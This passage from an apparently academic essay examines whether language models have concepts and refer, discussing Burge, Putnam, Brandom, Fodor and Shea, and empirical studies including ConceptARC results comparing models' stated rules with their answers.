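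The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between referring and not referring, when models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and referring are separate matters, and that many simple organisms have states that refer. Their reply is fair, but they also accept a stranger consequence of their theory. If an untrained network happened to start with exactly the same weights as a finished chatbot, it would behave in the same way, but its states would be about nothing, because no training had selected them. Someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can therefore ignore the question of reference, at least as this theory understands it.

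On this account, giving a model images or a robot body doesn't guarantee that its states are about the world. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions and succeeds whenever it finds the right pairs, so its training doesn't clearly select for states that track the things in the pictures. SayCan connects a language model to a robot, but its developers didn't retrain the language model on whether the robot's actions worked. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are better candidates because developers train them on images, language and movements together, which favours states that help the robot act successfully.

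Similar reasoning applies to tools. Giving a trained model a web browser changes the information it receives, but not what training selected its states to do. Training a model on whether its programs run gives it a task it can fail even when its text is plausible. The blog post also raises the question of whether the content belongs to the model, its temporary state or the whole tool-using system. If a chatbot looks up a patient's rash in a database and doesn't retain the information, it isn't obvious that the model itself represents the rash.

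### Sharing a concept one understands badly

A chatbot with states about rashes might still lack our concept of a rash, because it has never seen or had one. Butlin's answer draws on two arguments from the 1970s about how people share concepts through language.

Tyler Burge describes a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years. The man comes to suspect that it has spread to his thigh, but his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other condition. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people also use the word "arthritis" for ailments like the one in his thigh. His belief would be true there. Nothing inside him is different, so what he thinks must depend partly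 on how his community uses the word.

Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. He explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Most speakers can't identify elms or test for gold, but they can talk about both because some people in their community can identify them.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this kind of reasoning to models. Suppose the only thing Lucy has read about Peano is a claim on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so if Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false, but she is still talking about Peano. Models learn from words that people have already used to refer to things, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that models can refer with those words too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language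 Models* (2024) makes a similar point about concepts, that a model can defer to people just by adjusting its use of words to match the human usage in its training text. Butlin's condition is slightly stronger. He says a chatbot defers if it is disposed to change how it uses a word on learning that experts use it differently. For instance, it might call a mark from a felt-tip pen a "tattoo" and stop when the user corrects it.

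If these arguments are right, a bad explanation is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. A model that defines arthritis as inflammation of the joints or muscles makes much the same mistake as Burge's patient. The mistake is in its conception of arthritis and could matter a lot to someone who relies on the answer, but it doesn't show that the model is using the word for something else. The model's response to correction is more informative. A tester could tell it in one conversation that arthritis affects only joints, and in another that it includes bruises. If the model accepts both claims, it is deferring to whoever is talking to it. If it accepts the first but questions the second, it is following expert usage, as a sensible patient would.

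But deference alone isn't enough for having a concept. A parrot that says "arthritis" picked up the word from people who use it to refer to arthritis, but nobody thinks the parrot has the concept. If a thinker has concepts, deference helps determine which ones they are. Butlin appeals to it only after arguing that chatbots could have the right kind of representations.

Some philosophers also hold that a thinker whose understanding of a concept is strange enough doesn't share it. Unlike Burge's patient, who has felt arthritis but gets a textbook fact about it wrong, a chatbot may know the textbook but has felt nothing. Butlin cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy but learned English, earned a degree and wrote books. It would be hard to argue that she didn't understand the word "red". But she had touch, smell and a body, so her case only partly supports the chatbot's. Butlin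 allows that if some concepts, perhaps including *pain*, require the relevant experience, chatbots don't have them.

### The objection from missing intentions

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking of the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement was false, even though her listeners reasonably took her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) conclude in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that her intention helps determine what she said. They argue that this holds for every word, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. Sita needn't have a conscious plan, as long as a thought involving her concept of the animal explains why she produced the sentence.

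In their view, models lack even this, so readers supply whatever meaning the outputs seem to have, as they might if an ant happened to trace a sentence in the sand. They use the same point against Mandelkern and Linzen. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very lightweight, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have it either.

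Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against models rests partly on the claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true only of the numbers the model starts with. By the later layers, the numbers for "bat" differ between "The bat flew out of the cave" and "He swung the bat". If these later numbers explain the model's next words, they do much of what Sita's thought does for her.

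Their more general argument is harder to answer. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and the numbers inside a network don't seem to determine what those numbers are about. Their example is an imaginary language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a network trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English.

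But externalists like Burge should expect something like this. His patient is in the same internal state in both communities but has different beliefs in each. Posttraining would also tend to make the two networks differ. If speakers of English* ranked answers by their truth, they would usually prefer different answers from ours, unless their world differed from ours in a corresponding way. The argument is therefore most persuasive for a model trained only on prediction.

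### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether words need referents to be meaningful. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. We also know what a postage stamp is, even though a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a scent that intelligent ants leave on their letters. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so they conclude that reference can't determine the concept. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, such as *payment* and *letter*.

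People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a model could recover some of those concepts' roles from text, much as people can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, so it lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", but it has other parts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations doesn't determine what the related things are. A model may not mean *and* by "and" just because it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". An electrical AND gate follows the same pattern, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, and its states needn't represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more sympathetic to explaining logical words by their relations, but think this approach explains very few other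 words. It seems plausible for *prime number*, where relations to other mathematical concepts are most of what there is to know. It leaves out more for *rash*, since someone who had read every dermatology textbook but couldn't recognise a rash on an arm would lack something doctors need.

### Concepts as an interface

Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* offers an account of what such a person would be missing. Fisher's *Distinctively Human* illustrates this with the concept of lavender. We can use the concept in abstract reasoning: lavender is a purple plant, so some plants are purple. We can also use it to call up the look and smell of lavender, the movements of picking it and perhaps some nostalgia. Someone deciding whether to plant it by the front door may imagine how it would look there and hear the bees, then decide without first putting all this into sentences. Shea proposes that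 the same mental item both combines freely with other concepts and "plugs into" sensory, motor and emotional systems, which then simulate a situation.

Fisher argues that language models fail this test. ChatGPT gives useful advice about planting lavender by a front door, but it can't see, smell or pick lavender, so it can't simulate those experiences. She adds that models seem to have no long-term store of knowledge about lavender and just generate a probable continuation each time. This second argument is weaker, because a model can produce text one token at a time and still draw on information stored in its weights during training. The argument about simulation is stronger, at least for models trained only on text.

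In his reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that current systems can't carry out the kind of simulation that humans do, but he doesn't conclude that they have no concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A demanding definition could require working memory, control of attention and access to rich sensory information. A less demanding one might require only general-purpose combination, and would then cover young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. A system that met only the less demanding definition wouldn't thereby have the powerful kind of thinking that his book describes. Shea also wonders whether a model that has learned the similarities between colours from text already has something in which it could run a sensory simulation.

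This reply makes the disagreement easier to work through, because we can say what a model can and can't do without first agreeing on a definition. It also avoids the question of how much sensory simulation a person needs in order to have the concept of a prime number, which is awkward for the strict version of Fisher's test.

### Comparing model and human ratings

Researchers can measure some of the difference that Fisher describes. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compares ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rated dimensions, such as how pleasant or concrete something is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were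 sensory, such as how much people experience something by smell, and five were about actions with parts of the body.

The researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. On the seven non-sensorimotor dimensions, they found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of the 28 comparisons (seven dimensions for each of four models). The same was true of only 4 of 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of 20 motor ones, and all six involved GPT-4. Correlations with average human ratings can give a different impression. GPT-3.5's correlation was higher for how concrete a word is (0.71) than for how exciting or calming it is (0.64). But of these two dimensions, the researchers found lower agreement only on concreteness, presumably because people agree with one another more about it.

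Learning from images may help. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on dimensions that people's ratings link closely to vision. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across dimensions and 26% in Gemini's. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so images may not be the whole cause.

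The ratings measure conceptions. When asked how much they experienced things through the senses, the models answered that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* do. A model could do well on that question by knowing what people report, without any simulation. It could also do badly and still share the concept, as Burge's patient does. The results therefore support Fisher's view that models lack much of what surrounds a human concept of lavender, but they don't show that models can't refer to lavender.

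These models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract concepts such as *justice*. In one experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 nouns, and the researchers sorted the answers into sensorimotor, emotional, social and purely verbal ones. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer properties related to emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably better.

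When the researchers instead named the dimensions and asked for ratings, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. So models have much of this information but don't use it as people do when answering freely. A person asked about art may remember a concert and how it felt, while a model is more likely to list related words. This gap remained when the researchers varied the prompt and examined the effects of posttraining and image input, which suggests it isn't just due to chatbots' habit of writing like reference books.

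## Whether having a concept requires being able to explain it

A parrot can see red things, unlike a model trained only on text, but sight alone doesn't seem to give the parrot the concept of red. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, imagines training a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. He denies that even a perfectly reliable parrot has the concept, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that something red can't be wholly green. On his view, having a concept requires being able to use it in reasoning, and people reason by giving one another reasons and asking for them, so some ability to explain would be part of having the concept.

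### Labels and descriptions

Brandom also imagines a wand whose light goes on only when it points at something "grivey". It lights up for doorknobs and cats but not for microphones or dogs. Anyone with the wand could sort things into grivey and not grivey without knowing what they had found out about a doorknob. Brandom, following the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, says "grivey" is only a label because nothing follows from calling something grivey. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are also only labels until we learn that the owner put red ones on the boxes to throw out. A red sticker then describes a box, because we know what to do with that box.

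Michael Dummett argued similarly that understanding an expression requires knowing both when to apply it and what follows from applying it. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". Anyone entitled to say one is entitled to say the other. But the first can be true only if the speaker lives to write the book, while the second can be true even if they die before writing it. A sorting test checks only when a thinker applies a concept, so on this view even a perfect score can't show that the thinker has it.

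### Inference, reasons and answerability

Brandom describes a claim as a commitment. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain this in *The Testimony Gap* with his example of copper. Someone who says that an object is pure copper is also committed to saying that it conducts electricity, and ought to deny that it is pure aluminium. Whether they are entitled to the claim depends on their reasons. People in a conversation keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping, and can ask for reasons at any point.

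The best argument for requiring this for having a concept is that it explains how thinkers can contradict themselves. Suppose an electrician says that a wire is copper and a minute later says that it won't conduct. She has to give up one of these claims or explain how both could be true. If she saw no need to do either, we would doubt that she meant copper by "copper". A parrot that squawks "That's red" at a lemon has given the wrong response, but it has nothing to take back, because it doesn't treat any squawk as a reason for or against another.

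A requirement based on this picture could demand any of three things:

1. The thinker draws the right inferences, such as from "this wire is copper" to "it will conduct".
2. The thinker gives reasons when asked, such as that the wire is reddish under its coating.
3. The thinker is answerable for the claim. If the wire turns out to be aluminium, the electrician has to take back what she said, and her customer can blame her.

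Drawing inferences, giving reasons and being answerable for a claim don't always occur together. A small child may run to the door when the dog barks but be unable to say why they expect a visitor. A press officer may be answerable for a statement about reactor coolant that they barely understand. So answerability isn't just greater skill at reasoning, and a system could be very good at drawing inferences and giving reasons without being answerable for anything.

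### Whether a model can answer for what it says

Sparrow and Flenady think that language models can't assert anything. They point out that most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If asserting something is an action the speaker is responsible for, then machines can't do it. Sparrow and Flenady compare the outputs of AI systems to a parrot's squawks and conclude that the outputs have no conceptual content. In their view, we can still learn from a machine, but only if a person vouches for it. When a hospital relies on a model's diagnoses and nobody can check them, there is what they call a testimony gap.

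Sparrow and Flenady accept that ChatGPT could already say, at least sometimes, that red things are coloured and can't also be green. But they reply that concepts have consequences for action too. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words mean. In the same way, they say, ChatGPT can't stop when a light turns red, and nobody can hold it responsible for failing to.

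The point about stopping has become less convincing. A model that controls a robot can stop it at a red light, and a model that reports a bug in a program can go on to fix it. The point about responsibility is unaffected, since giving a model control of a machine doesn't make it a suitable target for blame. Sparrow and Flenady think blame makes sense only for something that could conceivably feel remorse, and that we couldn't tell real remorse from an imitation in something without an expressive face and body. They add that their argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

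The step from responsibility to concepts is more doubtful. A model that can't testify about copper might still be able to think about it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that Brandom counts judgements as commitments too, so something that can't commit itself can't judge. But remorse and punishment seem like too much to require for judgement. Someone with severe memory loss may be unable to answer today for what they said yesterday, and it might be wrong to blame them, yet they may still be able to tell copper from aluminium and say why. We can hold them to their claims in a weaker sense, by pointing out a contradiction and expecting them to resolve it. A model can do this too, at least within a conversation.

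In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on remorse. For Fenoglio, undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and where the speaker bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. When people talk to language models, only the people have this position. They decide whether an output is correct and whether to rely on it, and they answer for the results. So no behaviour could show that a model undertakes commitments, even if the model were more capable. Fenoglio intends this consequence, but leaves open whether future institutions could give some artificial system the necessary standing.

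This makes commitment rather like a medical licence, which doctors can lose without forgetting any medicine. If commitment is a status of this sort, Fenoglio's argument helps us decide who is to blame for a bad answer but gives us very little help in predicting how well the model will handle the next case. That may not bother Fenoglio, who treats whether models understand as secondary to where meaning and responsibility lie.

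One can also read Brandom's theory as supporting the claim that language models have concepts. He explains meaning mainly through the inferential relations between sentences, and a very large body of text contains a lot of evidence about those relations. Posttraining, in which people rate a model's answers as better or worse, looks a little like a community correcting a speaker, but a rating changes the model's weights without giving the model a reason or a chance to object. Learning which inferences people accept is also different from being obliged to accept them, and the obligation is what matters for Brandom.

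### Using concepts one can't explain

A strict version of the requirement leads to a regress. Suppose a thinker could apply a concept only by following a rule they could state. To classify a stanza as ABAB, they would need a rule such as "alternate lines rhyme". But using that rule requires the concepts *line* and *rhyme*, which would need rules of their own. Lewis Carroll described a similar problem for logic in 1895. If someone who accepts A and "if A then B" needs a further premise before concluding B, they will need yet another before using that one. At some point a thinker has to apply a concept or draw a conclusion without consulting a rule.

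Brandom agrees. He thinks people can treat one claim as following from another before they have words like "if" to say so. He also says only that a speaker's entitlement to a claim is always *potentially* at issue, so someone who calls a stanza ABAB needs something to say if challenged but doesn't need a rule for every occasion. On his view, the basic norms are implicit in how people treat one another's claims as right or wrong. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that this doesn't get Brandom out of his own dilemma. If norms are stated rules, they lead to the regress, and if they are only regularities in behaviour, they leave no room for mistakes. If she is right, Brandom hasn't explained where the norms come from, though it may still be reasonable to expect reasons from someone who has a concept.

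Grammar provides a more familiar objection. Fluent English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. Linguists call this tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. A defender of the requirement can answer that speakers don't need the concept of an adjective to follow the rule, so the example shows nothing about concepts. That answer works less well for a word like "the". Most people understand the difference between "I saw a dog" and "I saw the dog" but would struggle to explain it and would probably offer examples instead. So the requirement is reasonable only if giving examples and correcting mistakes count as giving reasons.

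Some experts also sort things without being able to say how. A common philosophical example is the people who separate day-old male and female chicks at great speed, supposedly without knowing what they are looking for. Most of us can't say how we recognise faces either. Brandom's distinction between when to apply a concept and what follows from it gives a good reason to say that such people still have the concepts. The chick sorter can say that the females will lay eggs and the males won't, and can justify trusting each verdict because the sorter's verdicts are nearly always right. The sorter can't give a process report, but Brandom's account doesn't require one. By the same standard, a model that couldn't say how it recognised a haiku would be no worse off than a person who can't say how they recognise a friend.

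The requirement looks least plausible for animals and infants, who have no language in which to give reasons. Brandom sees little point in arguing over the minimum needed for a concept. He is willing to let people count labels as concepts, provided they don't then treat those labels as descriptions. He ranks the use of concepts in layers, with labelling at the bottom and describing above it. A higher layer is the ability to use a description without asserting it, as in "If the light is red, we should stop", which doesn't claim that the light is red. Language models handle such sentences easily, so if we set answerability aside, they reach a layer that monkeys don't.

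But the line between labelling and describing is less clear than Brandom suggests. He allows that practical consequences can turn a label into a description, as with the stickers in the attic. The vervets' alarm calls also have practical consequences, since each prompts its own kind of escape, so they aren't much like "grivey". To exclude the monkeys, Brandom would have to say that they must both climb a tree when they hear the leopard call and treat climbing as the *right* response, and it is hard to see how anyone would test a monkey for the second.

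### Fodor's objection

In *Having Concepts*, Fodor holds that to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs as such. He rejects the view that having a concept consists in being able to sort things or draw inferences. He includes "as such" because, if dogs were Granny's favourite animals, someone could think about them under that description without having the concept of a dog. According to McGinn's *Fodor on Concept Possession*, Fodor later applied the same account to concepts as different as *table* and *prime number*.

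Fodor's first argument concerns which inferences a thinker would have to accept to have a concept. If thinkers must accept all of them, hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else, because almost everybody has some unusual belief about dogs, for example. People couldn't even disagree about dogs, since each would be thinking about something different. If thinkers must accept only some of them, there should be a principle that picks those out. The usual candidates are inferences that hold by meaning alone, such as from "bachelor" to "unmarried", but Fodor argues that nobody has explained what would make an inference hold by meaning alone.

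A defender could require a reasonable number of the inferences without giving a fixed list, much as we can recognise a competent driver without insisting on any particular manoeuvre. Burge's arthritis patient gets one important inference wrong but enough others right. This requirement is vague, but whether someone has a concept may be vague too.

Fodor also argues that the ability to sort things doesn't combine the way concepts do. We recognise blue things best in daylight and night-flying things best at night. Someone good at both could still be very bad at recognising Fodor's invented night-flying bluebird, which might be easiest to identify by its song. Yet anyone with the component concepts can think about such a bird. This is a strong argument against requiring a thinker to be able to sort things under every concept they have. Fodor thinks it also applies to inference, because people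 recognise even valid inferences only in good conditions, and nobody could follow a premise half a million words long. But the argument seems weaker there, because although you couldn't work out the bird's song, you could infer a good deal else about it from what follows from being a bluebird and from flying at night.

Fodor argues that it is circular to explain having a concept in terms of the inferences a thinker accepts. Christopher Peacocke proposed that to have the concept *and*, a thinker must find certain inferences compelling because of their form, such as the inference from "p and q" to "p". But someone might accept these inferences by reflex, or because of a rare disease. To exclude such cases, we would have to say that the thinker accepts the inferences because they understand "p and q" as a conjunction, which already requires the concept. The same worry applies to a language model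 that gives the right inferences about copper only because it has stored those sentences. Good inferences show that a thinker has a concept only if they depend on the thinker's understanding of the premises, so that understanding can't consist in making the inferences.

Brandom classes Fodor's theory of content with those that explain what a representation means by what reliably triggers it. He thinks a reliable trigger produces only a label, so such theories can't account for more than the parrot has. Fodor could answer that thinking about red things as red is different from squawking at them. But he says little about what this thinking involves, so his account is little help to anyone who wants to find out whether a model can do it. He thinks that how we know someone has a concept is a separate question from what having one is, and that philosophers keep confusing the two. A tester can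 accept this distinction and still treat inferences and reasons as evidence of having a concept, as Allen does with error correction in animals.

### Explanation as a sign of fuller mastery

A more moderate view is that a thinker can have a concept without being able to explain it, but that being able to explain it is part of having it *well*. Shea (2019), in *Concept-metacognition*, gives the example of someone who knows little about Higgs bosons except that physicists first detected them at the Large Hadron Collider. This person can wonder what Higgs bosons are, so they seem to have the concept, but they can explain almost nothing about it and won't get far by reasoning with it. A physicist has a much fuller mastery of the concept. Similarly, someone who can say why a stanza isn't ABAB is better able to fix it or to teach the scheme.

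On this view, an explanation is evidence of mastery only if whoever gives it also has those other abilities. A student who can only recite a memorised definition of ABAB would not count as having mastered the concept. The view also allows for degrees of mastery, which suits language models because they may be good at some uses of a concept and poor at others.

Shea is mainly interested in whether thinkers can tell how dependable their own concepts are. If you taste one hazelnut, you can expect the next to taste the same, but the same expectation about physical objects in general would often be wrong. *Hazelnut* is therefore a more dependable concept than *physical object* for this kind of prediction. A concept can also be less dependable because the thinker knows very little about the things it picks out, or keeps mistaking other things for them, such as acorns for hazelnuts. Concept-metacognition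 is judging or sensing such differences in dependability.

Doubt about a concept can be an explicit thought, such as "I haven't really understood this concept yet", or just a feeling that makes someone reluctant to rely on the concept. In work on inference, Shea argues that feelings about one's own thinking can influence how it turns out, even in someone who has no concepts of belief or entailment. A thinker with such feelings is doing more than applying a concept but less than explaining it. These feelings may also differ in kind. For example, a patient may be confident that glaucoma is a sound medical category but recognise that they know little about it, and so leave the diagnosis to an eye doctor.

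Psychologists have trained people to sort pictures of birds into new families, then asked them to predict how accurately they would sort unseen birds from each family. These predictions are roughly reliable, although just repeating the pictures can distort them. Confidence about a particular bird is a different measure, because a blurry picture can lower it without giving any reason to doubt that the person has the concept.

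A tester could try the same thing with a language model by asking it to predict, for each of five rhyme schemes, how many of 100 new stanzas it will classify correctly. A model that predicted 95 for every scheme, whatever its scores, would show no sense of which concepts it could apply reliably. If its predictions matched its scores, the tester would still need to rule out that it was relying on general knowledge about which schemes are hard.

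### Millikan's consistency testers

Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that people also check their concepts by comparing different ways of applying them. In *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts*, Shea illustrates her idea with a friend, Hemara, who seems tall in video meetings but turns out to be short in person. Hemara can't be both, so something is wrong with at least one of the ways you have been applying your concepts. Millikan calls the mechanism that detects such conflicts a consistency tester. She thinks it makes you less inclined to apply the concepts in those ways again, and that you tend to give up a concept that keeps producing contradictions.

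This kind of quality control doesn't require you to explain anything, think about your own thoughts, or know how you recognise Hemara. Robert Rupert objected that Millikan's account is circular, because she uses the checking to explain how judgements get their content, while checking whether two judgements conflict seems to presuppose that they already have it. Shea replies that we can describe the mechanism without mentioning content. It only has to detect that the thinker has formed both a representation and its negation, and then affect what the thinker does next. This reply leaves open whether consistency testers can explain content, but it means psychologists could investigate whether such testers exist.

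The evidence so far supports only part of the proposal. In Asher Koriat's research, people were more confident in answers they gave consistently when asked the same question several times, and their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Shea takes this as good evidence that people monitor their judgements for consistency. But people also tolerate surprising contradictions between judgements they make in different contexts. Shea knows of no direct test of Millikan's more distinctive claim, that a contradiction makes people less willing to rely on the concepts involved.

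A language model also has several ways of applying a concept, since it can both write a rhyme and judge one. Researchers can compare the results from outside, but a consistency tester would have to register a conflict between them within the model and change what the model did afterwards. GPT-4o did something like registering a conflict when it recognised that the words in its own ABAB stanza didn't rhyme. To test whether the conflict changes what a model does next, researchers could have it review one of its failed stanzas, without saying that anything was wrong, and then write ten more in the same conversation. For comparison, the model would also write ten after reviewing a stanza that did rhyme. If its later stanzas improved only after it had reviewed a failure, the conflict would probably have affected how it applied the concept, whether or not it could explain what a rhyme is.

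## Models that get the answer right but state a different rule

People can often apply a concept without being able to explain how. A language model can answer correctly and then give a clear explanation that uses the wrong concept. The best evidence of this comes from puzzles each designed around a particular concept, where researchers can check the model's answer and compare the rule it states with the one the designers intended.

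### Puzzles with a hidden rule

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now also called ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only very basic knowledge, such as knowledge of objects, numbers and simple shapes. As with plus and quus, more than one rule fits the examples, so the solver also has to assume that the intended rule is a simple one based on such knowledge.

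*Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that datasets like ARC supply the right grids but not the rules, which makes it hard to check whether a model found the intended logic. ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, is more useful for this. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test items.

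### Sorting the rules that models state

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 items to three models that reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, one digit per colour, in the text condition and as a picture in the image condition. The researchers also varied whether the models could write and run Python code. Each reply had to include a rule in words and a finished grid. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished human data from the 2023 study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures.

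With text and no Python, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, compared with 73% for people. Claude's score would have been 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. With images and no Python, no model got more than 7% right. Python raised o3's image score to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software, but barely helped the other two.

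The team then read each rule and put it into one of three classes. A *correct-intended* rule fits the examples and uses the concept behind the puzzle. A *correct-unintended* rule fits the examples without using that concept, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. Classifying the rules takes some judgement, but when four people independently sorted 192 of them, pairs of people agreed 85% of the time on average. The table shows the results with Python available. The middle columns are percentages of the correct grids only, and the last column is the percentage of all 480 items for which the solver stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct.

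| Solver | Right grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified | Intended, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 57 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 57 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 46 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 40 |
| Claude, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 3.0 | 14 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 24 |
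| People, images | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 | not known |

About 27% of o3's right answers in text came with a rule that was unintended or incorrect. The paper reports 7% for people, but the team couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the rules people gave. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%, still only a third of o3's.

### Removing the top and bottom objects

One puzzle shows grids with several coloured objects, and the intended rule is to remove the highest and the lowest. A human participant wrote almost exactly that rule. Claude did too in the text condition, where it said to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything in between.

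Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the value of their colour digits, and remove the first two on the list. This happens to fit every example, so the team classed it as correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong result on the test grid. The rule depends on the numerical order of the digits, a feature that the colours themselves don't have and that the puzzle's designers never meant to include. o3's rule was to delete every object of the smallest size, which was incorrect because it doesn't fit all the examples.

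An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. o3's stated rule was to return the middle element. Claude's was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Claude's rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, so both models would get the same accuracy score on this puzzle.

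### Why accuracy misleads in both directions

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 got 76% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for only 57% of the items, so accuracy overstates its competence if competence on these puzzles means finding the intended concept. Accuracy also exaggerates the difference between the models, because Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did but got 21 percentage points fewer grids right. In nearly a quarter of the cases where Claude stated the intended rule, it still produced a wrong grid.

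With images, accuracy understates competence. Gemini stated the intended rule for 24% of the items but got only 6% of the grids right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. Someone with poor eyesight might likewise understand that the top and bottom objects should be removed and still fill in the wrong cells. Visual errors in the grids don't fully explain the low accuracy, though, because o3 also found the intended rule less often with images (40%) than with text (57%).

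### Comparing the rule with the answer

These conclusions assume that the stated rules reflect the models' reasoning. To support this assumption, the researchers checked whether each rule described the grid the model gave with it, whether or not the grid was correct. It did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and condition, and they conclude that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

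The check shows that the rules were related to the answers. But it compares a rule with an answer, not with the computation inside the model, so Claude could have picked out the middle colour, reported its odd rule about frequencies and still passed. Models also wrote the rule before the grid, so a model could have fitted its grid to the rule it had just written. Ruling out these possibilities requires other measures of faithfulness.

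People's stated rules are also imperfect evidence of the rules they use. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* builds on an earlier experiment in which people learned invented categories and described their rules. The descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying. If the ConceptARC participants were similarly vague, some of their rules may have counted as intended because the descriptions left out details that would have shown otherwise.

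### A missing concept or a different choice

Gemini's rule about sizes and digits doesn't show that it lacks the concepts *top* and *bottom*, because Gemini could describe the examples without using them. Beger and colleagues call such rules mismatches with what the designers intended, not mistakes. The models also saw the grids as digits, so they could describe them in a way that people looking at pictures couldn't. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw digits.

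o3's results over several attempts suggest that it often had the concept and chose a different rule. It stated the intended rule in at least one of its text attempts for 412 of the 480 items, or 86%. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the items, its rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of them. A model that simply lacked a concept shouldn't find the intended rule on its next try. A tester could go further by telling the model that the digits are arbitrary labels and asking for another rule that fits. If the model then gave the intended rule, it would be hard to maintain that it didn't have the concept.

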